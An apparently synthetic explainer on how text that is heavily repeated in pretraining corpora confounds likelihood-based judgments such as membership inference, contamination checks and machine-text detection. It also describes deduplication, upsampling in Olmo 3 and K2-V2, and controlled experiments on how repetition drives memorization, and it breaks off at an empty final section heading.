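# Why text common in pretraining data confounds judgments of provenance and memorization

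## Likelihood scores and the judgments based on them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, most of it from the web. Some writing appears in these collections repeatedly, such as encyclopedia articles, licence notices, scripture and the opening lines of famous novels. Models predict text very well when it is heavily represented, meaning that it appeared many times in training, whether as exact copies, near-copies, quotations or many documents of the same form.

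People draw conclusions from likelihood scores, which measure how well a model predicts a text. Schools and online platforms use them to decide whether a machine wrote something. Rights holders and privacy auditors use them to argue that a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers use them to check whether test questions leaked into training, and use related quantities to trace an output to the training documents that influenced it. In all four cases, text can produce the score taken as evidence merely because it is heavily represented in the pretraining data.

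### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller values to other continuations. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

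Take an invented sentence, "Herons eat small fish", with one token per word and conveniently round probabilities.

| Token | Tokens before it | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herons | none | 1/16 | 2.77 |
| eat | Herons | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| small | Herons eat | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| fish | Herons eat small | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The product is 1/256. Such products shrink as texts get longer, so practitioners use an average instead. The loss is the average of the last column, here 1.39 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

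Now suppose that the sentence opens a popular nursery rhyme, and that the training data contained thousands of copies. "Herons" still has a probability of 1/16, but each of the three tokens after it now gets 0.9. The loss drops to 0.77 and the perplexity to about 2.2. A sentence that never appeared in the training data could have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't show that the rhyme was there.

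Loss, perplexity and average per-token probability all rank texts in the same order because each determines the others, as *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorization, explains. The terms are not always kept distinct, however. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) defines "log-perplexity", which is the loss, but then often calls it just "perplexity". The "high perplexity" of 2.20 it reports for one passage is almost certainly a loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.

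### What each judgment takes from the model

A language model generates text by drawing tokens according to their probabilities, so its output tends to have low loss under that model and similar ones. Human writers choose less predictable words. The simplest detector of machine-written text therefore computes a text's perplexity under some available model and treats a low value as a sign that a machine wrote it. Hans and colleagues refine this by dividing the text's loss by a measure of how well one model predicts another model's next-token guesses on the same text. This helps when the text was generated from an unusual prompt, but the method still classifies the US Constitution as machine-written.

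Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the task as a game in which a coin flip determines whether the tester receives a training example or a fresh example from the same source, and the tester must work out which it is. The simplest strategy is to classify a text as a member if its loss is below a set threshold. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, list the common refinements, including subtracting the loss under a second, reference model and dividing the loss by the text's compressed size. Both are meant to correct for texts that are easy to predict, whether or not the model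 was trained on them.

A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models. Contamination is the presence of those questions, or close variants of them, in training data. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, warns that a test sentence that also occurs in the training corpus gets an artificially high probability. An auditor can look for that high probability or, with access to the corpus, search it for strings that match the test items.

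Training data attribution estimates which training documents caused a given output, by estimating how much the output's probability would change if the model had been trained without a given document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured a similar difference directly. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7,814 documents inserted into the data. They then compared each document's likelihood under the resulting model with its likelihood under the institute's own run, which used otherwise identical data. They measured only the likelihood of the inserted documents themselves, whereas attribution can be applied to any output. Few people can retrain a model for every document they suspect, so attribution methods have to approximate the difference.

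### Four causes of low loss

Low loss on a text has at least four possible causes:

1. This document was in the training data.
2. Other copies of it, or quotations from it, were in the training data.
3. The text is formulaic, and a model can predict it without having met it.
4. A similar model wrote it.

As a causal diagram, this is four arrows that all end at "low loss". Fame is a further point in the diagram, with arrows to the first two items on the list, because a famous text has many copies and a large collection is more likely to include the particular copy in dispute when the text is famous. An auditor starts from the low loss and tries to infer one specific cause, which is legitimate only after ruling out the other three. For membership, as *TRAP* notes, text that is easy for every model looks the same as text that is easy because the model was trained on it.

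*N-gram Language Models* gives a toy example of a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test string "red red red red blue". A model that gives every colour the same probability has a perplexity of 3 on this string. A model trained on data where red was common, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89. The second model would have the lower perplexity even if the test string was not in its training data, because the string resembles that data.

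The same is true of real text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) lists losses measured before fine-tuning. The US Constitution's passage on "the supreme law of the land" has a loss of 0.111, and a notice identifying the file with the illustrated version of a book from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, has a loss of 0.130. The average per-token probabilities are roughly 0.89 and 0.88. The Constitution is among the most reprinted texts in English. The notice is a template in which a file number changes from book to book, and once that number has appeared, most of the remaining text is predictable. The losses are nearly equal even though the two passages plausibly appeared in the training data in quite different ways.

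A single exposure to a document also affects its likelihood far less than the kind of text does. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token on average, relative to a matched document that they had left out. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, scored a dozen famous lines with the 1B version of OLMo 2 and found a median loss of 1.90, against 3.57 for ordinary modern sentences written for the purpose. That gap is about 75 times the effect of one exposure. The comparison is rough, since one figure comes from whole documents and the other from single sentences, but the gap is so large that nobody should expect a raw loss to reveal a single exposure.

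### Words seen and copies trained on

It is easy to confuse the claim that a model was trained on certain words with the claim that it was trained on a particular copy of them. If the publisher of an annotated edition of *Pride and Prejudice* finds that a model predicts the novel's first sentence almost perfectly, that is decent evidence that the sentence was in the training data. But it is almost no evidence that the annotated edition was, because the same sentence is on thousands of web pages.

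The usual measure of how much of a text's wording a model has seen is n-gram overlap, the share of the text's runs of n consecutive words or tokens that also occur in the training corpus. For example, a ten-word sentence has four runs of seven words, and if two of them occur in the corpus, its 7-gram overlap is 50%. Duan and colleagues computed this for documents from the held-out part of the Pile, a public training corpus. These documents were certainly not members, and the Pile's makers had already removed any that duplicated the training part. The average 7-gram overlap was still 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for arXiv preprints, 62.3% for legal texts and 76.9% for GitHub code. A non-member can even reach 100%, because its runs may come from many different documents.

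Overlap counts only exact matches, so it misses a repeated sentence if a quotation mark is curly in one copy or a line break has moved. As Nik Khah points out, an exact count therefore gives only a lower bound on how often a model was trained on a sentence. Training on similar documents can also make a document easier to predict, even without shared strings. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted into the training data came from arXiv papers. Other arXiv papers, which they never inserted and had screened for long verbatim overlaps with the original training data, also became easier to predict, by 0.042 nats per token. For the inserted arXiv papers, the extra gain from being inserted was only 0.023 nats per token, less than the gain from training on similar documents.

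What an auditor needs to show depends on the dispute. A benchmark question is compromised if the model was trained on it and its answer from any source, so it is enough to show that the training data contained those words. A complaint that a company took text from one particular archive requires evidence that the model was trained on that archive's copy. For privacy, even looking for the exact words can be too strict a test. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential line about a product launch in the second quarter of 2025, where any paraphrase that keeps the date leaks the secret. A detector of machine authorship doesn't need to establish either the words or the copy, and the presence of either in the training data can cause it to make errors.

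### Why a good AUC can hide false accusations

The standard measure of how well a score separates two sets of texts is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive (a member, say, or a machine-written text) above a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends on both sets of texts as well as on the score. When Nik Khah used loss to tell the famous lines from versions with a word or two changed, the AUC was 0.83. It was 0.94 when the same lines were compared with the composed modern sentences. The sample is tiny and the intervals overlap, but the model and the members were identical in both tests. When Banaei and colleagues paired members with non-members of equal difficulty, the AUC of the loss fell to 0.519.

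Anyone who has to act on a score needs a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members above it. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including useless ones that flag half of all non-members.

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members of the training set. Among the 9,900 non-members, 5% (495 texts) contain wording that appears often elsewhere in the training data, and they all score above every member. Every member scores above the remaining 9,405. The AUC is high, at 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% the true positive rate is zero, because the 495 highest scores all belong to non-members. If the auditor lowers the threshold to catch all 100 members, 495 of the 595 texts flagged (83%) are false positives.

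The share of accusations that are correct is the precision. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, write it as

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p is the share of members among the texts screened, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example p is 0.01, TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.05, and the precision comes to 0.17.

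Measured results can be worse. Banaei and colleagues had a nearly ideal comparison model, from the same training run but without the inserted documents. No outside auditor would have such a model. Their score reached an AUC of 0.767, yet at a false positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the documents screened are members, a pool of 100,000 contains 200 of them, and the test flags about 8, along with 998 non-members. If half the pool are members, precision rises from under 1% to 79%. The test's precision therefore depends heavily on the proportion of members in the pool, which the auditor usually does not know.

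Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, using an image classifier as their example. Guessing membership from loss was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the guess should have been safest, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. An average can also understate the risk. A method that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet it seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. Detection of machine text also needs a low false positive rate, because each false positive labels a person's own writing as a machine's. Hans and colleagues therefore report their detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in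 ten thousand. They found that at false positive rates below 1%, the AUC was often uncorrelated with the share of machine text that a detector caught.

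## How some texts come to be repeated in training corpora

Much of the repetition in training data starts on the web. Sites mirror each other, newspapers run the same agency story, software projects ship the same licence, and critics quote the same passages. Developers add to it when they collect the same pages in crawl after crawl, remove only some of the copies, or train a model on selected sources several times. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace all this. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe in detail.

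### Copies on the web and repeated crawls

The most duplicated texts are seldom famous. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten public corpora for documents with identical text. The most common document in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. In RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models, it was a template for citing plant names, which appeared about 214,000 times.

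Counts of exact duplicates miss templated text whose details change from page to page. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, give the example of a flight advertisement in which little changes except the cities, dates and number of weekly flights. In C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, they found one cluster of 250,933 near-identical documents. In a corpus of news articles, 13.6% of the documents were near-duplicates, often because several sites had carried the same story, compared with 0.39% in English Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia contains so few near-duplicates, if a model has trained on its articles many times, it is because they were copied elsewhere or a developer chose to repeat them.

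Quotations are usually repeated less often than boilerplate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, sorted repeated passages by frequency and read samples. The most frequent were mainly page templates, navigation menus, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements. The less frequent passages included more ordinary prose, including quotations and reposts.

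Repeated crawling multiplies all of these. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, revisits the web regularly, and Olmo 3's web data came from 104 of its crawls between 2013 and 2024. Ettinger and colleagues had 38.7 billion documents after filtering out spam, non-English pages and other unwanted text. About 24% were exact copies of another document in the same crawl, and a further 43% were exact copies of a document in a different crawl, presumably in most cases because the same page was collected again. A page that stays online unchanged for ten years can therefore appear in the raw data dozens of times, even if nobody copied it.

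### How deduplication works

Deduplication means removing exact or near copies before training. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated their web pool in three passes, which together cut it from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents.

The exact-deduplication pass computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each document's text and keeps one document per hash, leaving 12.8 billion documents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the pass also keeps a mirrored copy of a page if its footer is different.

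Fuzzy deduplication is meant to catch such mirrors. It treats each document as a set of n-grams (here, runs of five tokens) and measures the similarity of two documents by their Jaccard index, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long. A technique called MinHash therefore reduces each set to a list of hash values, built so that the chance of two documents agreeing at any one position equals their similarity s. The list is divided into bands, and two documents become candidates for removal if they agree on every value in at least one band. With b bands of k values each, the probability of this is

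1 − (1 − s^k)^b.

Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 values. With these settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 become candidate duplicates about 90% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.5 only about 1% of the time. A further check removes false matches. This pass left 9.8 billion documents.

Shared quotations barely affect the similarity index. If two essays of 1,000 words each quote the same 60-word passage and otherwise have nothing in common, they share 56 five-word runs out of 1,936, a similarity of 0.03. Deduplication therefore keeps both essays, along with both copies of the quotation.

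The third pass looks for repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. It uses a suffix array, a sorted list of the text that follows every position in the corpus. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so a single scan can find them. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the method for training data, removed repeats of 50 tokens or more. They found a 61-word passage about wedding decorations that occurred 61,036 times in C4, even though repeated paragraphs had already been removed from that corpus. For Olmo 3, the minimum was 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, and the pass removed 14% of the text but few whole documents.

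### What deduplication leaves behind

The simplest gap is that passages can be shorter than the 500-byte limit. The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* has about 120 characters, so it falls under the limit no matter how many pages it is on.

Deduplication also misses near-copies when the corpus is processed in separate parts. Ettinger and colleagues split the corpus into 32 parts, called shards, for fuzzy deduplication, and compared documents only within each shard. If the assignment to shards is random, two near-copies have a 1/32 chance of landing in the same shard, so both remain about 97% of the time. On average, 8.7 of ten near-copies remain, as do about 32 of several thousand, one per shard.

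For repeated passages the outcome also depends on what happens to the copies that a search does find. Wang and colleagues analyse a rule that deletes every copy if a shard contains more than one. With C copies spread at random over N shards, the expected number of survivors is

C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

The main text of *Olmo 3* describes keeping at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, whereas its appendix describes removing all of them. The choice matters little for rare passages but a lot for common ones. With 56 shards, removing every copy that repeats within a shard leaves 8.5 of ten copies on average, but practically none of 2,000. Keeping one copy per shard would leave 56 of the 2,000. An auditor would have to search the released data to find out which rule applied.

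Even thorough document-level deduplication leaves a lot of repetition. Wang and colleagues applied MinHash across the whole of FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages, reducing it from 6.28 to 1.01 trillion tokens. They then counted repeated lines and sentences in a corpus deduplicated this way, treating those that differed only in their numbers as identical. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text. Sentences that occurred only once made up 42.9%, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 16.7%.

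### Deliberate repetition

After removing accidental copies, developers deliberately repeat some text through upsampling, which means showing a source or document to the model more often than it occurs in the collected data. They usually do this because the text they value most is scarce.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute chose its data proportions. The team trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. The tests covered mathematics, code and question answering. Too much repetition harms a model, so the method also limits how often any source can recur. Dividing a source's tokens in Olmo 3's final pretraining mix by the tokens collected from that source gives the average number of times its text was used in pretraining.

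| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens in the mix | Average repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

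The mix contains about two thirds of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks tokens, so the encyclopedia was not upsampled, but it includes the code three times. How heavily a source is represented varies by model and has to be looked up. The sources also overlap. FineMath is selected from Common Crawl, so the same page can also be in the web pool.

The averages conceal large differences within a source, especially for web pages. Ettinger and colleagues ranked the pages in each of 24 topics by a quality score, discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the rest at a rate that rises with quality. For a page at quality rank x, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best, the rate is

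C(x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)).

They chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that it yielded the planned number of tokens and its best pages were repeated at most seven times on average. The score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web text from chat data, instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A clear page on how refrigerators work may well have been repeated seven times, and a badly formatted copy of a famous poem may have been thrown out.

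*K2-V2* (2025) describes nearly the opposite policy for an open model with 70 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers also reduced each group of near-duplicates to a single document, but they recorded the size of the group and treated it as a sign of quality. A document with 2 to 5 copies got a sampling weight of 3, and the weight rose to 5 for up to 100 copies, 8 for up to 1,000 and 10 beyond that. Web pages with more than one copy make up about 37% of the training mix, and pages with only one make up 20%. The highest weight goes mostly to boilerplate, because groups of 1,000 or more were usually disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other templates, but such documents are under 0.01% of the mix. A text's popularity on the web therefore affects how often it appears in K2-V2's training, though the weights rise much more slowly than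 the number of copies. The Olmo 3 team knew of the evidence that copy counts indicate quality but chose to discard the counts.

### One speech on 2,000 pages

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 web pages reproduce a speech in full, each with its own header and footer. Every page passes the initial filters, and fuzzy deduplication matches any two copies it compares.

Without deduplication, the model trains on the speech 2,000 times in one pass over the corpus. K2-V2's recipe keeps a single page and gives it a weight of 10, so the model trains on it about ten times as often as on a page without copies.

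How often Olmo 3 sees the speech in training depends on the details of deduplication and quality filtering. If the 2,000 pages containing the speech are assigned to shards at random, fuzzy deduplication leaves about 32. These are then redistributed over 57 shards, which are searched for repeated passages. About 25 full copies of the speech remain if one occurrence per shard is kept, and about 18 if all repeated occurrences are removed. If these pages rank in the bottom 40% for quality, the model never sees the speech from this source. If they rank at the very top, it sees the speech roughly 175 times under the first rule or 130 times under the second. If the 2,000 pages had been identical to the last character, exact deduplication would have reduced them to one, and the maximum would be about seven. A model trained on a "deduplicated" corpus may therefore see the speech anywhere from zero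 to well over a hundred times.

Now suppose another 5,000 pages quote the speech's best-known sentence and are otherwise unrelated. Neither recipe's deduplication would remove any of these quotations, because the pages differ and the sentence is short. Olmo 3's recipe would drop some of the pages and repeat others, depending on their quality scores. The training data could easily contain the sentence thousands of times and the whole speech only a handful of times.

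### Later training stages and rewritten sources

Developers now often follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data. Olmo 3's midtraining data consisted of 100 billion tokens. Of these, 22.4 billion came from the top tenth of the web pages by quality, the pages repeated most often in pretraining. Another 10 billion were code from the earlier source, with half the files rearranged so that the model had to fill in a missing middle section.

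Midtraining also includes text derived from Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues had another language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and used 3.0 billion tokens of the result. These tokens make up 3% of midtraining, whereas Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute 2.51 billion tokens, or 0.04%, to the pretraining mix. An auditor who read only the pretraining table would therefore underestimate Wikipedia's role. The timing may also matter, since the team cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

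Rewriting also adds to sources that were already repeated. FineMath appeared an average of 4.5 times in pretraining, and a model also rewrote its best pages into 5.6 billion tokens of new text. An exact search for the original wording would miss much of the rewritten text. In another case, the team heavily repeated the form of existing problems in new wording. It generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and then added worked solutions in code and in conversation.

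K2-V2's developers used such methods in pretraining itself. They took high-quality web pages, appended model-written questions and answers about them, and included the results as a separate dataset that made up about 16% of the mix. Each page's full text remains before the questions, so the model can be trained on the page both with and without them. Their code appears in the mix in three arrangements: single files, files with a section moved so the model learns to fill it in, and whole repositories ordered by dependency.

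It is easy to miscount how often a Wikipedia passage appears in training data, because Wikipedia's share of the data mix does not reveal repetition within it. One data mix included both the ordinary articles and an extended version in which each article is followed by the abstracts of all the articles it links to. If 10,000 articles link to the one on France, its abstract appears 10,000 times in the extended version, even though nobody decided to upsample it.

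### Earlier corpora and undisclosed ones

Language models once saw Wikipedia several times during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 went through its 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times, and that Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix. *The Pile* (2021) describes a corpus that includes English Wikipedia three times, which raised its share from 0.8% of the collected data to 1.5% of the final corpus. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta's first LLaMA models made 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, which was 4.5% of the mix, 2.23 passes over a collection of books, and only one over most other data. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model trained on four passes over PG-19, a set of old public-domain books, and six over another book corpus.

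These choices explain many of the duplicates that Elazar and colleagues counted. In the Pile, 139 million of the 211 million documents had at least one exact duplicate. These documents formed 64.6 million groups, averaging just over two copies each, and they attribute the duplicates to the deliberate repetition of sources. In RedPajama, about half of the documents were duplicates. Researchers have built many membership tests on open corpora like these.

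For most leading commercial models, outsiders cannot count how often a text appeared in training. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data, and two years later K2-V2's developers wrote that the data behind frontier models had increasingly become "black boxes". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages, and says the team reduced categories overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Nobody can work out from "17% code" whether the model trained on a particular repository once, five times or never. An outsider can still count how many copies of a text are on the web today, but not how many of them the developer collected, how many it removed or how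 often it repeated the rest.

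## What repetition does to a model's predictions

A model's loss on a text starts to fall with the first exposure, but the model usually can't recite the text word for word until much later. The delay depends on the model's size, how much other text it trained on, and when in training the copies appeared. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the texts and decided at random how often to repeat each one. Counting copies in an ordinary corpus is less informative, because frequently copied text also tends to be a different kind of text from the rest.

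### Inserting text a known number of times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of models built for such experiments. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they made a standard model, trained only on the web text, and a perturbed model, also trained on inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages about recent events, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions. The inserted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

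The texts assigned zero copies serve as a control group. Chance alone separates them from the repeated texts, so a systematic difference in loss must come from the insertions. These are the AUCs for telling the two groups apart by loss, in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
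| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Invented biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Questions from MMLU, a benchmark | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test performs close to chance on text with one copy in the training data and almost perfectly on text with 64. The biographies become detectable after fewer copies than the book passages, probably because each contains an e-mail address and a random identifier that no model could predict in advance, so repetition can lower the loss more.

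Repetition lowers a model's loss on a passage before it makes the model more likely to reproduce the passage exactly. Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens the first 50 tokens of each Wikipedia passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly. At four copies, the model's loss was measurably lower than on unseen passages, but its exact recall began to differ from that on unseen passages only at 16. Extraction, or getting a model to reproduce a training text verbatim, therefore misses exposure that loss can reveal.

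Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured recall over much longer texts. They trained three models on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from Project Gutenberg books and the rest from educational web pages. They took groups of 500 8,192-token excerpts from the books and repeated each group a different number of times, between 1 and 128. The table gives the length, in tokens, of the longest continuation that each model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token prompt. The number of excerpts that reached this length is in brackets.

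| Model size | 8 exposures | 16 exposures | 32 exposures | 64 exposures | 128 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion parameters | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion parameters | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

With fewer than eight exposures to an excerpt, no model recited more than 50 tokens of it. After 128 exposures, the largest model recited 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, from about half of the excerpts.

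### Model size, corpus size and timing

Larger models need fewer copies, as the table and the Hubble models show. One reason is that they are better at language in general. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of Pythia, a family of open models, with new passages inserted at set intervals. Among models of the same size, later and presumably better checkpoints memorized longer stretches. The models also usually memorized ordinary passages better than the same tokens shuffled. But language skill cannot be the whole explanation, because *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models memorize faster even when the training data have no statistical structure to learn.

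Models memorize repeated text less when they train on more text overall. Wei and colleagues inserted the same copies into a smaller and a larger corpus, and on nearly every task memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. A text with 256 copies recurs about every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about every 2 billion in the larger. The experiment cannot show whether the wider spacing itself or the additional training on other text weakens memorization.

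This makes it risky to apply a threshold from these experiments to a commercial model. The Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger corpus. If relative frequency alone mattered, 64 copies in Hubble would correspond to about 1,900 in Llama 3's data. But the largest Llama 3 model is far bigger than Hubble's, which lowers the number of copies needed for memorization. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance at that scale.

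Timing can matter as much as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which all the copies fell within one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no memorization of copies confined to the first quarter, but with copies confined to the last quarter it memorized more than a model trained with the same copies spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints, memorization rose until the last copy and then decayed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model does much of its memorizing early in training. The two results are compatible if the texts Pythia memorizes early keep recurring, as heavily duplicated text in an ordinary corpus usually does.

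### When repetition does not lead to recitation

Changing the training objective can almost entirely remove the link between exposure and recitation. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, recited 84 of them verbatim. The researchers repeated the training with a "goldfish loss", which leaves a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model does not learn to predict them from that text. This model recited none of the articles, but the word sequences its output shared with them were still about twice as long as those of a model that had never seen them.

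Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, was pretrained with the goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models recalled book passages inserted up to 128 times no better than unrelated book text. With the ordinary training used in the Xu experiment, a model would have reproduced many such passages word for word.

Other training objectives make it unclear how many times a model has seen a passage. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment with controlled repetition, again with up to 128 copies, on models that learn to supply a missing middle section. The cut falls in a random place each time, so the passage a tester asks for may not match any middle section the model was trained to supply. Developers rearranged some of the code in Olmo 3's midtraining and in K2-V2 in this way, so the same difficulty applies there.

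Recall also depends on the tester's prompt. Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt did not begin at the start of the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. A shift of 64 tokens was enough to reduce recall. A tester who starts in the middle of a chapter may therefore get nothing from a model that could recite the chapter from its first line.

### Earlier studies of natural duplicates

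Before most of these experiments, researchers counted the copies already in a corpus and compared the counts with what a model could reproduce. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* for GPT-Neo, a model family with up to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They sampled sequences that occurred between 2 and 900 times, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted exact completions. The share completed rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, and by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts also extracted more sequences from the largest model, 65% with 450 tokens compared with 33% with 50.

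Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models produce sequences from their training data without a prompt. The models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would have produced it only ten times as often.

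Neither team chose which texts were copied often. Licences, menus and page templates are copied often, and they are also easy to complete. Carlini and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series, repeated tokens and common phrases, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the recitation therefore depended on the training data, but a model could complete some sequences without having seen them in the Pile.

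Differences in the kind of text can even reverse the tendency for memorization to increase with repetition. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words, memorized more of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196. The less frequent group consisted mostly of whitespace.

Kandpal's numbers contain a further hint of confounding. If tenfold copying raises regeneration 1,000-fold, doubling the copies should raise it about eightfold. Yet when Kandpal and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the whole corpus, regeneration only about tripled. Highly copied text may be easier to regenerate for reasons other than the copying. The comparison isn't clean, though, because extra passes also repeat all the text that competes with it.

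Removing copies gives better evidence than counting them. Lee and colleagues trained models on C4 with and without its repeated passages, so others could compare the same sequences under both conditions. Carlini and colleagues found that, among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6% and the model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 1.2%. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each model and found about 20 times less training text in the samples from the deduplicated-data model. However, deduplication did not reduce reproduction of sequences with more than about 100 copies. Carlini's team suspected that the search for duplicates had missed near-identical copies.

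### Near-copies and fragments

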